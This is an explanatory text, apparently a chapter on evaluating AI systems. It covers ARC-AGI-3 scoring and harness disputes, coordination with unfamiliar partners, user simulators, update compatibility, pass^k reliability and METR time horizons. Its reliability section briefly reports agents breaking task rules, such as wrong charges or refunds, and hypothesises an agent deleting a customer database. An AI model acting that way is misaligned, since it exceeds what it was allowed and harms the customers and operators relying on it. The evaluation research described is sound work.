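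The designers also had to make the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check is lenient. Suppose each game needs a 400-line program, and 300 of those lines are the same. A joint program needs 500 lines, which is only 37.5% shorter than 800, so the games pass even though they share three-quarters of their solution.

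### Checking the games on people

For version 2, ARC Prize tested tasks on more than 400 untrained people. For version 3, it recorded 486 members of the public making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, usually for up to 20 minutes, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. A game that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of qualifying. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used ARC Prize's logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

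There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and use many rules that don't appear in the public ones. Official scores come only from private games, because a program that replays people's moves gets 100% on the public set. The semi-private set still carries a small risk of contamination, as does any private test of a commercial model.

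### Scores and limits

Versions 1 and 2 score whether the answer is right. Version 3 also scores how many actions it took. If h is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and a is the number the AI system took, its score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so the last counts for a third of the game's score. That score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average across games.

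Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes extra actions. A system that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, while one that finishes three levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%. Someone who needs the job finished would prefer the first system despite its lower score.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a system that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper considers the effect on scores negligible, since completing a level that slowly would earn less than 4% for it. But a stopped system also can't reach later levels. Suppose a system would take six times the human number of actions on level 2 and match people on the other four levels. It would score 87% without the limit but only 7% with it.

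ARC Prize also had a spending limit of $10,000 per model, which Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. That limit evidently no longer applied in September 2026, when runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791. Even $18,817 for 55 games is about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. The score doesn't reflect this difference in cost, because it measures only how much experience a system needs with a game.

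### How fast the scores rose

On ARC-AGI-2, the best models scored about 3% in May 2025. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, ARC Prize reported. A system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per task. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 90.4% for Claude Opus 5.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The table shows semi-private scores on ARC Prize's own harness, the software around the model:

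| Tested in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The earliest scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed the prompt to encourage models to write notes for later turns, and it didn't retest six earlier models because of the cost.

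More systems have scored above 97% since then. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. The list doesn't specify the harness, but it has Astra at 99.95% rather than 62.7%, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table above.

### The model or the model with its harness

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses context features that OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories, a process called compaction.

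ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning matters a lot on the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. On the Standard harness, a little reasoning is worse than none, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

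OpenAI had already found that memory was a problem for GPT-5.6 Sol. In ARC Prize's harness at the time, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 frames, while people need about 50 actions for one level of a game called vc33. The harness could therefore drop the start of that level before the model finished it. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which condenses older messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

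OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it tests without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

Both harnesses test more than the model itself. The Standard harness also tests how well the model writes notes for itself, and it is useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

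Astra in ChatGPT or Codex is closer to the system that scored 99.9%. If an employer has built its own software around the model and that software discards the model's reasoning, its staff may get a system closer to the one that scored 62.7%, or worse. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so an employer could fix the problem. A collaborator who switches between products should therefore not assume that her experience carries over, even if the model is the same.

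Some harnesses also contain help with the task itself. ARC Prize built one with as much human insight as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3% on the public games. A score like that mostly measures the designers' knowledge of the games. This doesn't apply to Astra's 99.9%, because the adapter has no strategies for particular games.

ARC Prize originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because it believed their benefits didn't carry over to unseen games. Its evidence was a harness from Duke University, whose designers had worked on three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but left it at 0% on BP35. This is weak support for the policy, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games, so the harness did carry over to one of the two new games.

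### What each side claims

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the point when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, says that the model effectively reached human parity on the benchmark and calls it a "meaningful step change". But ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the benchmark's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

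Critics objected to how people reported the score. TNW points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. The 62.7% is also above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, and Astra scored it on harder games.

TNW also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Choosing the best level of reasoning effort made little difference here, since all six adapter scores were above 96%. The choice of harness mattered much more, and ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

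### Why the scores rose so quickly

One explanation is better handling of novelty. Astra had presumably never seen the private games, yet with the adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize, which designed the games, had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, but found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

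But a small number of actions doesn't prove that a system learns quickly. An experienced gamer would also need fewer moves than most people, because she has seen mazes and patrols before. In Chollet's terms, her P is larger. To tell whether Astra learns faster or just started with more knowledge, we would need to know how many similar games it had practiced on.

ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles, whether intentional or not, inflated scores on versions 1 and 2 of its ARC-AGI benchmark. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, the hidden test puzzles contain little that is new to the model, even if none has leaked.

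Its main example is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors, but in its reasoning the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", as ARC does. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but much weaker evidence that Google aimed for a high score, because hundreds of ARC tasks have been public for years.

For ARC-AGI-3, the best evidence of this kind comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

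A player who knows the rules before trying anything must be relying on experience of similar games or on clues in the opening screen. Ning thought the pattern fit training on this genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic trained on. Kamradt replied that the weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller.

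The difference in size is hard to interpret because ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency when calculating scores. If a system finishes every level but goes from using five times as many actions as humans to using the same number, its score rises from 4% to 100%. The same improvement might be a modest gain on another test. The result from the unusual game is more informative, but it comes from only one game.

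Publishing the games doesn't seem to be enough to make them easy for models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, listed in November 2026, scored 96.5% on the version 1 puzzles, 81.7% on the version 2 puzzles and 2.55% on the version 3 games, though it had as much opportunity as other recent models to learn from public discussion of the games. High scores probably require either deliberate practice or a more capable model, and a weak harness may also have lowered this model's score. The result suggests that skill at the puzzles doesn't predict skill at the games well.

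The rapid rise most plausibly reflects both real improvement and growing familiarity with the format, but the published scores can't show how much each contributed. Whether or not a developer trained for the format deliberately, a score near 100% gives a collaborator good evidence about how a system handles small games with fixed rules, but weak evidence about how it would handle a kind of task that nobody has published.

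A better test would change what the system has to do with a rule it has learned. *PotARCin* (2026) does this with version 1, checking whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related applications. In the earlier example, a model that fills the right holes should also be able to identify which of two new grids follows the rule.

Researchers can also invent another format, but they need to test models on it before publishing it, and with the harness people use. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores came from tests run before publication but without that harness, so they probably understated what some models could do in ordinary products.

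A collaborator can run a small version of this test herself. She could make up a filing system with a few unusual rules, show the AI some filed documents, and count how many corrections it needs before it files new ones correctly. If she gives the same examples to a colleague, she can compare how quickly the two learn, as long as neither has used a similar filing system before.

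## Testing an AI partner with people it has not met

An AI agent may have to do a familiar task with a new partner. If it has practiced only with copies of itself, it may have settled on habits that work perfectly between copies but that no newcomer could guess.

Having a program practice with copies of itself, known as self-play, has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. In a competitive game, an opponent's unexpected move is often a mistake that helps the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the program was relying on a different move.

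### Cooking with a stranger

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built Overcooked-AI, a test of this based on a video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can in 400 steps. There are five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks easily block each other.

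The researchers trained agents with three kinds of partner:

- Copies of the agent itself.
- A small population of agents that were all learning together.
- A program that imitated people, which the researchers had trained on half of their recordings of human pairs.

They used the other half of the recordings to train a second imitator, which stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners but far worse with the stand-in. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was a worse cook than a well-trained agent. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the stand-in as a control, like the model trained on a new hospital's own data. The self-play and population agents scored far below this control, while the agent trained with the human imitator came closer to it.

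Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, and each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored significantly higher overall. It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the upper of two pots, so it stood waiting for soup there while the person filled the lower one.

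The advantage was smaller with people than with the stand-in, possibly because people adapt. Some learned the route that the self-play agent stuck to, and they kept out of its way.

The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers excluded 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well the agent works with willing partners, but some users of a product will obstruct the agent on purpose to see how it responds.

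### Conventions that strangers can't guess

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) isolates the problem in a simple game. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Self-play agents settle on one of the nine levers, say the fourth, and score 1 every time. An agent that someone else trained in the same way also settles on one of the nine, but the chance that both chose the same lever is only one in nine, so together they can expect 0.11 points. They would have scored 0.9 if both had chosen the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out. Self-play never leads to this choice, because an agent playing with a copy of itself scores less with that lever.

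Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, and let φ be a relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the fourth and seventh levers. Self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximizes the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all such relabelings. "Always choose the fourth lever" averages 0.11, because the partner's fourth lever could be any of the nine. "Always choose the 0.9 lever" still scores 0.9, because no relabeling can swap it with a lever that pays 1.

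This is the best choice if the partner reasons in the same way, but people might not. If 60% of people would choose the leftmost lever and 30% the 0.9 lever, choosing the leftmost lever would earn an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.27 for the 0.9 lever. Two other-play agents can also fail to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game with two rounds. After matching in the first round, the players could both repeat their choice or both switch, and relabeling doesn't favor either rule.

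Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about color or number. The colors are interchangeable, so self-play agents can give them arbitrary meanings. One agent hinted a particular color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

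The table shows average scores for agents playing with copies of themselves and with separately trained agents of the same type. Some agents were also trained to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training | With itself | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

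Scores with copies therefore reveal almost nothing about how these agents do with strangers.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. A high score with unfamiliar agents therefore doesn't show that an agent can play with people, though a low score is a good reason to reject it.

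Playing with strangers is hard for people too. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports a later Hanabi experiment in which two agents built using human data did better with a wide range of unfamiliar players than human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. The experts still seemed to do better than the agents when their partner was another expert, though there were few such games. A test with new partners should therefore include, for comparison, a human who is also new to those partners.

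### Language models as partners

Language models learn from text full of human conventions, which might help them coordinate with strangers. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) by pairing models from different companies in simple games.

In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which costs 5 points, or signal for free by leaving a light on or off. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. If p is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, and he always guesses, signaling is worth

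10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall is worth 5, so Alice should signal only if p is above 75%. With a stranger, she has little reason to put p above 50%.

The models often signaled with the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for "dog". As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so even a copy could not learn the animal from the light.

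More capable models weren't reliably better. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually made the safe choice. Among newer systems, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

A shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the agents consistently remove the wall. But the same instruction made them too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention while playing. In another game, where clues depended on word meanings, models matched human scores and used the same strategies as people. The models seem to share some human conventions but also to treat arbitrary choices as if everyone shared them.

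### Choosing the partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) applies the idea of held-out data to partners. Agents can practice on the test environment's map and rules, but not with the "background population" of agents they will face in the test. Poor results are then more likely to come from unfamiliar partners than from an unfamiliar map.

An average over many partners can still hide failures with unusual ones. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a remedy from software engineering, where programmers write small "unit tests" for cases that might break a program. Their tests for Overcooked-AI cover three kinds of situation:

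- Unusual states of the kitchen. If someone has left a finished soup on the counter, the agent should deliver it, whoever its partner is.
- Unusual partners. If the partner insists on delivering a soup, the agent should get out of the way.
- Partners that the agent can only recognize by remembering what they did. If the partner has stopped moving, the agent should take over the partner's work.

The researchers wrote several versions of each test, because trained agents can react to irrelevant details such as where an onion lies. No agent trained with deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning agent scored 86%, 95% and 75% on the three kinds of test, so the tests weren't unreasonably hard. Training agents from more varied starting positions raised their test scores but lowered their average reward, so the average alone would not have shown the improvement.

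A small user study cannot replace such tests. If a behavior occurs in one game in 500, a study of 60 games has an 89% chance of missing it. But unit tests cover only the situations somebody thought of.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for human players on more than 147,000 human games of Hanabi, to make testing with human-like partners cheap and repeatable. They keep the stand-ins on a server so that developers can't train against them. A developer registers an experiment in advance and gets 1,000 test games. All the human games came from one website, whose players follow a shared family of conventions, so a high score is better evidence that an AI would play well with that community than with members of a board game club.

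### When a program plays the user

Stand-ins may also miss much of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games of Overcooked played by people with games played by programs trained to imitate people, and found that the programs didn't cover the full range of ways people divided the work.

Tests of language-model agents have a similar problem. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests about flights or online orders, and another language model usually plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

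Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier than real people did. They tended to give all the details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with four models built to simulate users or behave like people than it did with real people, but the researchers think this was because those models struggled to follow the instructions.

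τ-bench counts a task as a success if the database ends up in the right state, and customers often disagreed. They judged 70.6% of the "failed" conversations successful. Some of these customers were probably right that another outcome was acceptable, while others may not have noticed a mistake in a database they couldn't see.

A single simulator also can't represent every group of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 18 of the retail tasks with people in four countries. In the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

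They also report that simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks. GPT-4o failed these in all five simulated attempts but completed them 30.8% of the time with Americans. Part of this difference is probably chance. If GPT-4o completes a task 20% of the time, it still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so it would have done better on some of these tasks in a rerun with the same simulator.

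*HAS-Bench* (2026), which measures how much human participation helps an agent, repeated part of its test with different simulators and found that the benefit didn't depend on any particular one. But if all the simulators are unrealistically patient, agreement between their results won't show it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same way. The people need freedom to behave naturally, so *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) gave participants each task's goal and constraints but left out the emotions and behavior that the original instructions prescribed.

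### When the partner changes

Developers can make a familiar partner unfamiliar by updating it. A user may have learned which of the old version's answers to trust, and the new version may fail on some of those cases. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* points out that an update can therefore make the system more accurate but the team worse. A simple measure of an update's compatibility is

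(cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. Its user has learned exactly which ones, so she accepts those answers and does the other 200 cases herself, getting 180 right. Together they get 980. The new version gets 880 right: 720 of the original 800 and 160 of the other 200. Its compatibility is 720/800, or 90%. If she still accepts its answers on the original 800 cases and does the other 200 herself, the team gets 720 + 180 = 900. The team's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, even though the system's rises from 80% to 88%.

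If she learned the new pattern perfectly, she would handle only the 120 cases that the new version gets wrong and get 108 of them right, for a total of 988. That is 8 more correct cases per 1,000 than before the update, but until she adjusts, she gets 80 fewer. She would therefore need 10,000 cases after adjusting to make up for every 1,000 she handles with her old habits.

A compatibility of 90% is only slightly higher than the 88% that a new version with 88% accuracy would score if its errors were unrelated to the old version's. The lowest possible score would be 85%. Developers should therefore report compatibility together with both versions' accuracy.

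*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* found that standard training methods didn't produce compatible updates in three high-stakes domains. It proposes an extra training penalty for errors that the old version didn't make. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can make it less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts this trade-off to each user, and the gains varied widely between users. The right trade-off depends on which cases a user brings. If all 80 new errors are about tax law, they don't affect someone who never asks about tax.

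### Learning where a partner fails

How much harm an update does depends on how quickly people can learn a new pattern of errors. Practice could correct the beliefs they form from a single answer. But most experiments on human-AI teams give people little chance to learn, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026).

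A review found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone. A later re-analysis of 74 studies from that review found that the typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and that participants were never told the right answers. Only ten studies gave this feedback in any condition.

The table compares conditions with and without feedback. The numbers are the team's advantage over whichever partner did better alone, in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals.

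| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When the AI explained its answers, teams with feedback did better than teams without it by an estimated 0.60 standard deviations (0 to 0.94). When it didn't, there was no evidence that feedback mattered. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. For example, someone can learn to distrust explanations that cite a certain symptom after seeing them repeatedly lead to wrong diagnoses.

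This is promising but weak evidence that people can learn where a system fails. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so other differences between studies could explain the pattern. Both intervals for teams with feedback also include zero. A clearly positive score would be informative, because people have to know which of the AI's answers to reject to score above zero. Someone who learned only that the AI was usually better, and always accepted its answers, would score zero.

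Most of the studies also reported only average performance, which mixes people's first attempts with their last. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. Even with feedback, learning can be slow, as it was in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment.

A better experiment would give feedback during practice to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then have everyone decide which of the AI's answers to accept on new cases without feedback. Some of those cases should be of a kind not seen in practice, to show whether people had learned a general pattern or just remembered particular mistakes. The researchers could then switch to an updated model without telling participants and count how many cases people need before the team does as well as it did with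 the old model.

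## Measuring reliability over repeated use

Someone who gives a system the same kind of job every day needs to know how consistently it succeeds, and average accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose system A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while system B always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, so both average 90%. If we pick a task at random and run it eight times, A's chance of eight successes is 0.9⁸, or 43%. B's chance is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸, or 58%.

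B does better because its failures fall on fewer tasks. B's user can also learn which half of the tasks she doesn't need to check, while A's user has to check everything.

The advantage in the first calculation disappears if every run is a different task. B, like A, has a 90% chance of success on each new random task, so its chance of succeeding on eight in a row is also 43%. The difference therefore matters most to people who repeat the same jobs, such as a company that runs its payroll every week.

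### All of the attempts or at least one

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure used above, pass^k. It is the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Pass@8 is above 99.99% for both A and B.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic tests on eight versions of a program and keep one that works. Pass^k is more relevant to an airline, which can't rebook a customer eight times and keep the best result.

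To estimate either measure, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a, the estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

pass^k is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and pass@k is the share in which at least one did. For a task with six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 96%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56% for pass^2, and this shortcut overestimates it on average.

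In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on the retail tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test with simulated customers. Its pass^8 was about 25%, so a shop that gave it the same request from eight customers would have had about a 75% chance of at least one failure. If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, as B is to a lesser degree.

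*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate to measure consistency separately from accuracy. For GPT-4o's retail results, this ratio is about 0.41. The ratio can't replace the success rate, because an agent that solves the same tenth of the tasks on every attempt and always fails the rest gets a perfect 1.

These trials also leave out some of the variation an agent meets in real use. The customer's instructions and the database stay the same in every trial, and only the messages differ. Two real customers with the same request would probably differ more from each other than two runs of one simulator do.

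### Four kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers other ways an agent can be unreliable. The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measurements. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The study used two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, without 24 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

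| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, actions and costs | Low consistency of outcomes in all models |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were still sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after finishing | Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better but didn't always separate successes from failures |
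| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. System A scores 0.64 and system B 0.68. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success will score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because its observed success rate will differ from 50% by chance. Small differences between low scores are therefore hard to interpret, especially on a benchmark with 26 tasks.

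Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. This variation is harmless if every method works, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

The main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The small improvement in the overall score partly reflects how the researchers built it. The score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, but two of the three robustness measures, which make up two-ninths of the score, were already near their maximum for most models and had little room to rise. The low consistency of outcomes is stronger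 evidence because it doesn't depend on how the researchers combined the measures. However, they tried only one harness per benchmark, and the same models might be more consistent with another.

The overall score excludes safety for a good reason. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that deletes a customer database in 1% of tasks, though few companies would consider the two equally acceptable.

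How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers have widely adopted imperfect coding assistants because a person reviews the code. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but would be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own.

### Longer tasks and higher success rates

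The more reliable a system must be, the shorter the tasks people can hand over to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which it should succeed half the time. Its 80% time horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the length of the task. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success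 rates.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, reports METR figures that put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes. Raising the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1 therefore required tasks about 5.5 times shorter. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so each further fourfold rise in the odds shortens the task by the same factor. The horizon would be about 4.6 minutes at 94% success and 50 seconds at 98.5%.

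Those last two figures are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish horizons for such high success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could make the result invalid. If one task in 50 is impossible because of a fault, even a perfect agent will only reach 98%.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons persists in later models. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. That makes the 50% horizon at least about four times as long, but the exact ratio is unknown because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

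Estimates were already uncertain below that limit. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. When evidence is this limited, choices in the analysis have a larger effect on the estimates. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

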